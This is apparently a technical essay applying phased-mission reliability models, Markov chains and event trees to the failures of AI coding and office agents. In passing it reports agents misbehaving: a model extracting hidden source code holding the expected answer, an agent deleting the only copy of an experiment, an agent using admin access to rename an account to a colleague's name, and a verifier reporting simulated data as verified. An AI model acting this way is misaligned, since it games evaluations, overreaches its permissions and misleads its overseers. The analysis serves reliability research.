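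The figure of 0.81 is correct only if both parts work when stage two begins. But the system has a 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 probability of completing stage one with one part broken. The multiplication counts these runs as having an 81% chance of completing stage two, but they cannot complete it. This accounts for the whole error, 0.18 × 0.81 = 0.146.

An analyst could instead use the probability that each part has lasted since the start of the mission, which is 0.81 by the end of stage two. Stage two then succeeds with probability 0.81² = 0.656, and multiplying by 0.99 gives 0.65. That product is slightly too low because it counts failures in stage one twice. Esary and Ziehms prove that the correct answer lies between these two products if the parts are independent and nobody repairs them.

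They also justify a shortcut called cut cancellation. An analyst can delete a minimal cut set from one stage if it contains a minimal cut set of a later stage. In the example, stage one fails only if both parts fail, and stage two fails if either one does. The analyst can therefore ignore stage one's condition and calculate the probability that both parts last to the end. The rule doesn't work in the other direction, because a part that breaks in stage two can't undo a success in stage one.

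### Strict stages early or late

The order of the stages can matter as much as the reliability of the parts. *Phased-Mission System Analysis Using Boolean Algebraic Methods* (Somani and Trivedi, 1993) considers a system with three parts, A, B and C, that each fail at a rate of 0.0001 per hour. The mission has a strict stage that needs all three parts, a medium stage that needs A and at least one of B and C, and a lenient stage that needs any one part. The table gives the probability that the mission fails, first with 10 hours for each stage and then with 1 hour for the strict stage, 10 for the medium stage and 100 for the lenient stage.

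| Order of stages | Equal lengths | Unequal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, medium, lenient | 0.0040 | 0.0013 |
| Strict, lenient, medium | 0.0050 | 0.0114 |
| Medium, strict, lenient | 0.0060 | 0.0033 |
| Lenient, strict, medium | 0.0070 | 0.0308 |
| Medium, lenient, strict | 0.0090 | 0.0328 |
| Lenient, medium, strict | 0.0090 | 0.0328 |

When the stages have unequal lengths, the worst order is 25 times as likely to fail as the best. All three parts have to last only one hour if the strict stage comes first, but 111 hours if it comes last.

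Latent failures also make the probability of failure jump when a stricter stage begins. *Reliability analysis of general phased mission systems with a new survival signature* (Huang, Aslett and Coolen, 2018) recalculates a model of a space mission that visits an asteroid and then a comet, with a long hibernation before each. The probability that the mission has failed is 0.33% just before the comet stage and 0.40% just after it starts, although no part breaks at that moment. It reaches 1.06% by the end of the mission. The comet stage therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the risk, though it takes up only 1.5% of the five-year mission.

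### Three ways to calculate the result

Esary and Ziehms convert a phased mission into a single-stage system. For example, they replace each part in stage three with three imaginary parts, one for each stage so far, all of which must work. This produces an ordinary fault tree, which a program can solve with a binary decision diagram. The tree grows with the number of stages, so 20 parts and five stages give up to 100 basic events.

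A Markov chain uses the probabilities at the end of one stage as the starting point for the next. In the two-part example, stage one ends with both parts working (0.81), one working (0.18) or none working (0.01). When stage two begins, the analyst moves the 0.18 to the failed state. Both parts then survive stage two with probability 0.81, so the mission succeeds with probability 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.66. Ma and Trivedi (1999) note in *An algorithm for reliability analysis of phased-mission systems* that a chain can represent recovery from faults but may need up to 2ⁿ states per stage for n parts, which is about a million for 20 parts.

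A survival signature reduces the work by counting parts of the same type instead of tracking each one. It gives the probability that the system works, given how many parts of each type survive each stage. Suppose only two of the three parts in Somani and Trivedi's system survive the medium stage. Two of the three equally likely pairs include A, so the signature is 2/3. The analyst calculates the signature once and can then combine it with any distribution of lifetimes. However, parts count as the same type only if they are used in the same stages, because otherwise they may age differently. Huang and colleagues relax this condition for parts with constant failure rates.

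### Repair between stages

Repair can make the simple multiplication correct. If a crew always finds and fixes a broken part between the two stages, both parts work when stage two begins and the correct answer is 0.80. *Reliability analysis of phased mission systems* (Alam, Song and colleagues, 2006) uses this condition to model each stage separately. If the crew finds and fixes the part with probability r, the mission succeeds with probability 0.656 + 0.146r, which is 0.73 when r = 0.5.

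When the parts are repaired independently of one another, analysts can give each part its own small Markov chain instead of building one large chain. Wang and Trivedi (2007) do this in *Reliability analysis of phased-mission system with independent component repairs* and combine the results in a binary decision diagram for the whole mission.

Somani's method is similar and suits a factory that uses two machines in turn and repairs whichever is idle. But it checks the system's state only at the end of each stage, so it misses failures that the system recovers from within a stage. Somani says this is acceptable only if the state at the end is what matters. For an AI agent, what happens during the stage often matters too. If an agent deletes customers' records at noon and restores them by evening, the method counts the stage as a success, even though the customers were without their records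 for the afternoon.

### A coding agent in four stages

The following model of a coding agent is purely illustrative. It comes from no published study, and all its numbers are invented.

A company asks an agent to write a program that emails invoices to customers. The agent assumes that every customer record contains an email address. This is true of the sample records it has read, but not of accounts that customers opened by phone.

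| Stage | Condition for success | Effect of the wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The plan covers the request and fits the code and records the agent has read | None |
| Edit | The program runs and does what the plan says | None |
| Test | All the available tests pass | None, unless a test includes a record with no address |
| Deploy | The program handles every real record | It crashes at the first record with no address |

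Like the broken fire apparatus, the assumption is faulty from the first stage but matters only in the last, which is also the strictest.

Suppose the agent makes a wrong assumption of this kind in 10% of its runs and a coding slip in 20%, independently. The tests catch 95% of slips but only 20% of wrong assumptions, because the agent wrote most of them on the same assumption. The agent correctly fixes everything the tests catch. Even a sound program fails 1% of the time when deployed, for example because of a wrong setting on the server. The probability of a successful deployment is

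(1 − 0.1 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.05) × 0.99 = 0.90.

When the stages are measured separately, the first three always end in success, and sound programs deploy successfully 99% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a predicted failure rate of 1%, but the true rate is 9.8%.

The model also helps decide what to improve. Halving coding slips would reduce the failure rate only from 9.8% to 9.4%. Checking the plan against real customer records would reduce it to 3.6% if the check caught 80% of wrong assumptions.

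### Do real agents fail this way?

There is good evidence that they do. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (July 2026) describes how a patch can follow the prompt, pass the available tests and still break a rule that isn't written in the code. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a database agent that fails to exclude deleted records from an early table. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the results are too high.

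*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traces such errors in 188 runs in which a coding agent's patch failed the validation tests. In 127 of them, at least one defect stemmed from a false claim by the agent. Of these claims, 38% were about the existing code, 34% about the requirements and 28% about how the fix would work. In one case, a tentative guess about a requirement turned into a bypass of a permission check.

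*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. Independent failures could explain this result, since an agent with a 97% chance of completing each request would complete all twenty only 54% of the time. Stronger evidence that errors carry over is that agents did nearly as well building on other agents' code as on human code when the agents' code had been verified. This suggests that the main problem was unnoticed mistakes.

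The same experiments cast doubt on the agent's ability to repair its own work. When asked to review code, agents could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. Telling an agent once that its work was wrong recovered part of the loss, but restarting it without that information did not. In the two-part example, r would depend mostly on whether someone finds the broken part.

*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) proposes having the agent list its implementation choices and the reasons for them, without asking it to judge whether they are right. In the invoice example, someone who knows about the phone accounts could then spot the mistake before deployment.

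### Where the fit breaks

Coding agents often don't go through the stages in order. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes agents that edit the code before locating the bug, or search for it again after a patch. *From Plan to Action* (2026) shows a run in which the agent inspected files for three steps, edited the code in the fourth and submitted it, without reproducing the bug or testing the fix.

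Skipped stages are easy to add to the model if the agent skips them at random. If the invoice agent randomly skipped the tests in 10% of runs, its failure rate would rise from 9.8% to 11.7%. If it tended to skip them when it was wrongly confident in its plan, the rate would be even higher, and the analyst would need data on how skipping and misplaced confidence are related.

Returning to an earlier stage is harder to model, even though a Markov chain can include an arrow from testing back to editing. If each round of tests had a new 20% chance of catching the wrong assumption, five rounds would catch it 67% of the time. But if the agent runs the same tests five times and none includes a record with no address, the later rounds add nothing. The model's state would therefore have to record what the tests cover. *CodeTracer* (2026) divides finished runs into stages even when they loop, by labeling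 each return to a stage separately, but predicting the loops in advance is harder.

Agents also invent new stages. Zhang and Prescott's *Using Reliability Analysis to Support Decision Making in Phased Mission Systems* offers a partial answer for drones that change their mission in flight. Before the drone takes off, their method prepares for every task it can perform, so that a computer can quickly compare the possible new missions. This works because the drone has a fixed list of tasks, each with its own fault tree. If a coding agent decides to write a script to clean up the customer database, it adds a stage that has no fault tree. The length of a stage is less of a problem, because *Reliability modeling of multi state phased mission systems with random phase durations* and Somani and Trivedi's method both allow it to vary.

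The biggest difference from hardware is that an agent's "parts" are mostly beliefs and plans. A pump starts out working and fails at some rate per hour, whereas the invoice agent's assumption was wrong from the start. Replacing a broken pump usually restores the system, but after correcting the assumption, someone still has to find and change the code and tests that the agent built on it.

Deciding which beliefs to count is also hard. The failing runs in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* contained 4,741 false claims, about 25 per run, but only 182, or one in 26, were key to a defect. A model that treated every false belief as a failed part would therefore greatly exaggerate the risk, and to build one that included only the key beliefs, an analyst would need to know in advance which they were. An AI reviewer refuted 17 of 20 key claims in one group of runs, but it also flagged about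 26 other false claims for each one, so a person reading its report would still have had to work out which mattered.

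## Thousands of recorded agent runs: compounding errors and recovery

The invoice example used invented error rates, but some of them can be replaced with rates measured from recorded runs of real agents. Researchers have measured how success falls as tasks get longer and how often agents recover from mistakes. They disagree more about the causes than about these measurements.

### Independent steps and a constant hazard

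Suppose a task has N steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If one wrong step ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability p^N. This probability falls below one half at 69 steps when p is 99%, and at 693 steps when p is 99.9%.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat this only as a baseline, because agents can recover and because their errors aren't independent. In their general formula, the probability of getting through N steps without failing is

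(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N),

where λ_t is the hazard rate at step t. The baseline is the special case in which every λ_t equals 1 − p.

Much of the data on longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has agents attempt them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a curve fitted to the results gives it a 50% chance of success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time. Under this model, the 50% horizon h is a half-life, and the agent completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), so doubling the task's length squares the probability of success.

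Under this model, the horizon for any success rate p is ln p / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 39 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 (about 1/7) | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 (about 1/69) | 104 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 (about 1/693) | 10 seconds |

Ord lists 1/70 for both 99% and 99.9%. The second figure must be a mistake, because he says in the same list that each further nine divides the horizon by ten.

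The measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are lower than the predicted 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18.

In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which accepts a new analysis of METR's data using the Weibull distribution. The success probability becomes 2^(−(t/h)^k), and the hazard rate falls over time if k is below 1. Every model had a k significantly below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37.

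For an agent with a two-hour horizon, changing k from 1 to 0.6 raises the chance of completing an eight-hour task from 6% to 20%, but cuts the 99% horizon from 104 seconds to about 6 seconds. Neither 99% horizon is well supported, because METR's original curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. An analyst who needs 99% reliability therefore can't get a usable figure from this data.

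*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains agents' success rates without dividing tasks into steps. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the winner of a contest from the two sides' ratings. If the agent's rating is its horizon h and the task's rating is its length t, the agent succeeds with probability h/(h + t). The 80% horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same ratio as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This model assumes that longer tasks are harder, not that errors accumulate, yet its curve fits about as well as a constant hazard does, so a good fit to success rates is little evidence of how agents fail.

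### Human time is a poor clock

Horizons have become much longer since then. METR (2026) estimated in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. This estimate counts cheating as failure. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. The definition of failure, the top event in a fault tree, therefore affects this estimate more than the shape of the curve does.

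METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

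A time horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually take much less time than people on the tasks they complete. The time people take is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. If the hazard were constant and the half-life were 30 minutes, the success rate would fall from 95% to 50% over that range.

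*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 actions by an agent, while programming tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score, which includes credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

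### How mixed tasks imitate a falling hazard

METR's data compare different tasks, so a falling hazard rate doesn't necessarily mean an agent gets safer during a run. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average hazard is 2.55% at the first step. After 50 steps, 95% of the easy runs but only 8% of the hard ones are still going, so the average hazard has dropped to about 0.5% even though no individual run has become safer. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

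METR's results for GPT-5 show that tasks do differ this much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would succeed on only 1 task in 64, and all six would fail on another 1 in 64.

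This also limits the value of a second attempt as a spare, because it often has the same fault as the first. If two attempts were independent, both would fail 25% of the time. With METR's thirds and even odds on the mixed tasks, both fail about 42% of the time.

### After the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the steps of 2,518 agent runs and released more than half of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. The runs cover software engineering, computer use through a text terminal, and data analysis in biology. They average 10 to 33 steps, depending on the field, and the longest have 200.

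Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. For software engineering and computer use, the data also include a label for every step. A step counts as wrong if the agent commits to a decision that is wrong given the evidence it has at that point and that leads away from any solution. Annotators agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake and on where the first one was.

After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. According to AI judges that read its later reasoning, the agent never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of runs. When nothing was visibly broken, it caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

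| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

A wrong step therefore makes the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. The overall recovery rate of 30.5% depends heavily on the mix of runs, because the study included more than three times as many computer-use runs as software runs. With equal numbers of each, the rate would have been about 45%.

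Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery to feedback. The software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes, but failing tests often exposed them, and passing tests confirmed the fixes. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but had no comparable way to check a fix. This explanation is plausible, though the tasks and models also differed between the two fields, and nobody reran the software tasks without tests to see whether recovery fell.

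You can't tell from the step labels alone whether a run is likely to fail. At the rates in the table, a streak of wrong steps lasts 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. But most computer-use runs with a mistake fail, because later steps can be sensible in themselves and still build on something wrong. In 84% of failed runs in these two fields, the last step was correct. A Markov chain with only the states "last step correct" and "last step wrong" would therefore classify most of these failed runs as healthy.

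An agent can also cause harm while solving its task. In one run, the disk was full, so the agent deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their data, of which 75% were irreversible. If the top event of a fault tree is data loss, a recovery rate based on solved tasks is the wrong input.

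### Does one mistake cause the next?

Mixed difficulty could also explain why wrong steps cluster. Suppose that half of all steps are wrong in 8% of runs, only 1% are wrong in the other 92%, and no step affects the next. A wrong step then probably means the run is one of the bad ones. The next step is wrong 41% of the time after a wrong step and 3.1% of the time after a correct one, almost exactly the figures for software engineering.

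Real runs probably combine both effects. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which inserting wrong outputs into a model's history lowered its later accuracy. They also cite a study that compared runs with the same model and task, where a departure from the usual sequence of tool calls raised the chance of another at the next call by 22.7 percentage points. So mistakes do seem to cause further mistakes, but these results don't support a causal factor of 11 to 14.

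The distinction matters for a dynamic fault tree. If one mistake causes the next, correcting the first one early prevents the later ones, but if the task is too hard for the agent, correcting one mistake leaves the hazard rate as high as before.

### Evidence that agents ignored

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the final failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

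In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the mistake before the failure. An agent acted on it in only 7 of them. In 41, the evidence reached an agent but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. No response completely removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

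However, we can't infer from this how often agents recover, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. Their sample excludes any run in which an agent fixed its mistake and completed the task. TRAVERSE includes such runs, so its recovery rates are a better guide.

An AI model, Claude, did all the annotation, and nobody has measured how well it agrees with people on the same questions. The only partial check uses 88 runs in which people had already marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The earliest fault Claude marked was within one step of theirs in 59% of these runs and later than theirs in 11. Some disagreement is expected because the two labels mark different things, but it makes the exact median of 18% uncertain.

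A text search, which doesn't depend on the AI's judgment, showed that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. A failure model that includes only the agents' mistakes would leave out this failure.

Wang and colleagues also found that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

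### A chain with three states

Wang and colleagues use a small Markov chain to show why recovery matters. The agent starts clean. At each step, a clean agent becomes contaminated with probability q, meaning that it has made an error and still relies on it. The error could be anything from a wrong date in the agent's notes to a renamed user account. A contaminated agent recovers with probability r, fails irreversibly with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

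Let q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, which are illustrative values. Without recovery, the agent is still clean after 100 steps with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048. The probability that it is contaminated but hasn't failed is

0.03 × (0.97¹⁰⁰ − 0.95¹⁰⁰)/(0.97 − 0.95) = 0.062.

Together these give a survival probability of 0.11. With recovery, the clean probability C and the contaminated probability X change at each step as follows:

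new C = 0.97C + rX

new X = 0.03C + (0.95 − r)X

Starting from C = 1 and X = 0 and repeating this 100 times gives:

| Recovery per step, r | Chance that a contamination ends in failure | Survival to step 100 | Clean at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The second column, b/(b + r), is the probability that a contaminated agent fails before it recovers, similar to the races against repair at the power plant. This probability explains most of the result. At r = 0.25, the agent becomes contaminated in about 3% of clean steps, and one contamination in six ends in failure, so the hazard rate is about 0.005 per step. Over 100 steps, that gives a survival probability of about e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, close to the exact figure of 0.64.

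Halving the error rate q without recovery would raise survival from 0.11 to 0.31. Adding a recovery rate of only 0.05 instead would raise it by the same amount.

A fault tree without repair cannot express this chain because each of its basic events happens at most once. A sequence enforcer can require contamination to come before failure, but this reproduces only the first row of the table. Adding recovery as a safeguard that works five times out of six overstates survival, because the tree still allows only one contamination per run, while the chain averages about two. Contamination happens within 100 steps with probability 0.95, so the tree would give a failure probability of 0.95/6 = 0.16 and a survival probability of 0.84. The models with repair from the power plant study can return to the clean state and become contaminated again.

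TRAVERSE gives a rough idea of realistic recovery rates. If b stays at 0.05, recovering from 72% of contaminations requires r = 0.13, and recovering from 19% requires r = 0.012. With the same q, the probability of surviving to step 100 would be 0.49 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. These conversions are crude because TRAVERSE counts solved tasks, and a run can contain several mistakes.

Better detection could raise r, but detection is hard for AI models too. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in recorded runs, and even the best found it in only 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. Scout, a small model trained for the job, did better. When Scout chose the best of several finished runs, success on one computer-use benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Choosing among finished runs adds redundancy without repairing any of them, so it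 wouldn't undo harm done during a discarded run.

### Constant, rising or all at once?

In the three-state chain, the hazard can rise even though the probabilities are constant. Without recovery, the chance of failing at the next step grows from 1.1% after 10 steps to 2.8% after 100, because more of the surviving runs are contaminated. With r = 0.25, the chance levels off at about 0.5% within ten steps. An agent with good recovery could therefore appear to have a constant hazard rate even though its mistakes make failure more likely.

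Mittal (2026) argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that success follows a "geometric law", r^H, where r here is the probability of getting a step right and H is the number of steps. This is the same formula as the p^N baseline. Across 10,664 runs of nine models, mostly older or smaller ones, this curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

Mittal's projections don't follow this law. The average r is 0.61, which would give a success rate of 0.61⁸ = 0.02 for an eight-step task, but Mittal projects 0.42. For 100 steps, Mittal projects 0.24, while 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. No single r fits both projections, because 0.42 at 8 steps requires r = 0.90 and 0.24 at 100 steps requires r = 0.986. Mittal doesn't explain the discrepancy. It would arise if the projections average r^H over tasks with very different values of r, since the easy tasks would keep the average up after the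 success rate on the hard ones had fallen almost to zero.

The most realistic task in the study also fits the law badly. Agents had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run with two or four steps, in 87% with eight steps, and in 13% with sixteen. Given 87% success at eight steps, the law predicts 76% at sixteen. The drop to 13% looks more like the agent suddenly reaching a limit.

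Mittal cites a fall in accuracy per step, from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last, as evidence that the hazard rises. But this accuracy includes steps taken after a run has failed, whereas a hazard rate counts only runs that haven't failed yet. If errors were permanent, accuracy would fall even with a constant hazard, and by much more than Mittal reports. In a 30-step run with a 10% chance of a permanent error at each step, average accuracy would be 0.59 in the first third and 0.07 in the last. The observed 0.44 means that many runs either recovered or never went wrong.

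Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than the baseline predicts. They ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs. Their argument uses two models and assumes that each longer group of tasks has twice as many steps as the one before. Applied to the average of all ten models, the same assumption points the other way:

| Length of task for a person | Average success | Baseline prediction |
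|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% | 76% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 60% | 58% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 51% | 34% |
| 2 hours or more | 52% | 11% |

Even the two models in their example beat the prediction on the longest tasks. Mistral Nemo succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with a prediction of 0.7%. The flattening doesn't prove that hazard rates fall within a run either, because these averages mix easy and hard tasks.

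Some runs do fail suddenly. Wang and colleagues cite a simulated vending business in which every model had runs that failed this way, for example after the agent misread a delivery schedule. Khanal and colleagues looked for "meltdowns", which they define as a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses within five calls. They found meltdowns in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models. This measure may wrongly count an agent that is switching to a new approach, and it would miss one that repeats the same call forever.

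However, derailment can't be the general rule. Agents in TRAVERSE often recovered from a first mistake, especially in software engineering, and about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point.

The three-state chain is a better starting point than any of these curves for modeling one agent on one kind of task, because it can produce a constant hazard, a rising hazard or, when b is large, sudden failure. But three states may be too few. When Mittal shortened the history that agents could see, success fell faster as tasks got longer, so an agent's next step depends on its history as well as on whether it is clean or contaminated.

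*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. Larger collections of ordinary runs won't separate the effects of mistakes from those of difficult tasks. To do that, researchers could run the same agent many times on the same task, insert an error at a random step in half the runs, and record how long the agent takes to remove it. This would measure r directly and show how much a mistake raises the hazard rate.

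## An office agent that renamed an account: branching and the missing simulator

An AI agent has no equations like those for the heated tank, so anyone building a dynamic event tree for an agent needs another way to generate its next action and the response to that action.

A run from a simulated office shows how hard this is. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary software company built for testing agents, with a code repository, shared documents, a task tracker and a chat system. A language model plays the agent's colleagues in the chat. Wang and colleagues describe the run in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent had administrator access to the chat, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then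 sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied, and the account kept its new name.

Xu and colleagues mention what may be the same run, but say that the agent renamed another user. An analyst would have to check the log to see which account was renamed, because a false name on a colleague's account could mislead other people in the company long after the run.

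Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent. The task wasn't long either. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, by a different Wang and colleagues, measures a task's length by the fewest useful actions that would complete it, so repeated failures don't make a short task look long. By that measure, the office task might need fewer than ten actions.

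### How fast the branches multiply

If the agent has three options at every action, a tree for 98 actions has 3⁹⁸ paths, or about 6 × 10⁴⁶. Most of these come from the waiting, but the 17 actions before it alone allow 3¹⁷ paths, or about 129 million.

A probability cutoff kept the tank's tree small. If the agent's three options are equally likely at each step, each path has a probability of 3⁻¹³, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷, after 13 actions. By then, a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ has removed every branch, and the waiting has not started. The dropped branches have a total probability of 1, so the analyst can only bound the probability of failure between 0 and 1.

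Real agents are probably more predictable than this. Suppose the agent takes its usual action 97% of the time and each of two alternatives 1.5% of the time. With the same cutoff, the finished tree contains every path with at most two departures from the usual action, or 19,209 paths. But a run of 98 actions includes about three departures on average, so these paths have a total probability of only 0.43, and the tree leaves out the rest.

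### The option nobody listed

These calculations assume that the analyst knows the options. A pump in the tank can fail in only two ways, by sticking on or sticking off. For an agent that needs to reach Alex, an analyst might list searching the staff directory, asking someone else, and giving up. The analyst would probably not list renaming an account, because it does nothing to reach him. The list also has no natural end, since the agent can run any terminal command or Python code and click on anything in a web browser.

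Adding a branch for "anything else" would make the probabilities sum to 1. But a simulator couldn't continue from that branch, because the branch doesn't specify what the agent did.

The analyst could instead look for the agent's options by sampling many next actions from the same point in the run. But 1,000 samples would miss the renaming with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, if the agent would rename the account 1 time in 1,000.

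Listing what the agent's account has permission to change may be more useful. The list would include user names, because the agent was an administrator. It wouldn't show how likely the agent was to rename anyone, but the company could remove the permission without knowing that.

### Four ways to shrink the tree

One remedy is to branch only on actions with outside effects. With three options for each of the two such actions, the tree has nine paths. But it leaves out most of what went wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, evidence of the mistake appeared in front of the agent twice, and it didn't respond either time. Noticing the mistake would have been an important branch, but the rule excludes both noticing and waiting for 81 turns because neither changes anything outside the agent. In 92 of the 95 failed runs in their main study, no action touched a shared or third-party system, so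 a tree built by this rule would have no branches for those runs.

Merging similar states would deal with the waiting, because 81 nearly identical turns could become one state with a loop. But it is hard to decide which states are similar. If the analyst merges all states in which the office's computers contain the same data, the tree can't distinguish an agent that believes Alex has received the question from one that knows he hasn't, although the two will act differently.

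Merging all states that look the same to the agent causes the opposite problem. Li (2026) tested agents on requests that time out in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* When an agent asks a service to charge a customer and gets no answer, the service may never have received the request, may already have carried it out, or may still be working on it. Li compared pairs of cases that differed only in whether the request had gone through. The agents' first actions matched in 87% of pairs, about as often as in repeated runs of the same case (82%). An analyst could therefore merge the two cases to predict what the agent does next, but not to predict the result, because a second request charges the customer twice in only one of them. States could be merged safely only if they matched in both the state of the office and everything the agent has read and written, and very few would.

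A third approach is to sample whole runs instead of using a tree. This needs no list of options, so the renaming would turn up if it were common enough. The cost depends on how rare the renaming is. With the best model that Xu and colleagues tested, a run took 27 steps and cost $4.20 on average. If the agent renames an account in 1 run out of 1,000, an analyst needs about 3,000 runs, costing $12,600, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating its probability to within 10% would take 384,000 runs, by the 384/p rule for rare failures, and cost $1.6 million.

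Finally, the analyst can save the state at a critical point and restart from there many times, as in importance splitting. A thousand restarts from just before the agent opened the administration page would show how often it renames an account in that situation. The analyst would still need to know which situations to save and how often agents get into them.

The saved copy also has to be complete. That is feasible in Xu and colleagues' office, which runs on open-source software that the tester can reset. *UndoBench* (Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, excludes checkpointing and some other methods from its main comparison. Checkpointing is excluded because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote cloud or payment service. If several branches share a real mail server, an email sent in one branch shows up in the inbox for all the others. Wang and colleagues also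 cite a study of five agent frameworks in which a restored agent made a payment twice. This can happen because a restored agent writes its request again, and the service may treat it as new if the wording changes slightly.

### Who plays the office?

Sampling and restarting both need a simulator with two parts, one for the agent's decisions and one for the office's responses. The obvious choice for the first part is the agent itself, since a simpler imitation would be unlikely to rename the account.

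Running real software in a sandbox gives the most accurate responses, but it takes a lot of work. Xu and colleagues needed 20 people and about 3,000 hours to create their 175 tasks.

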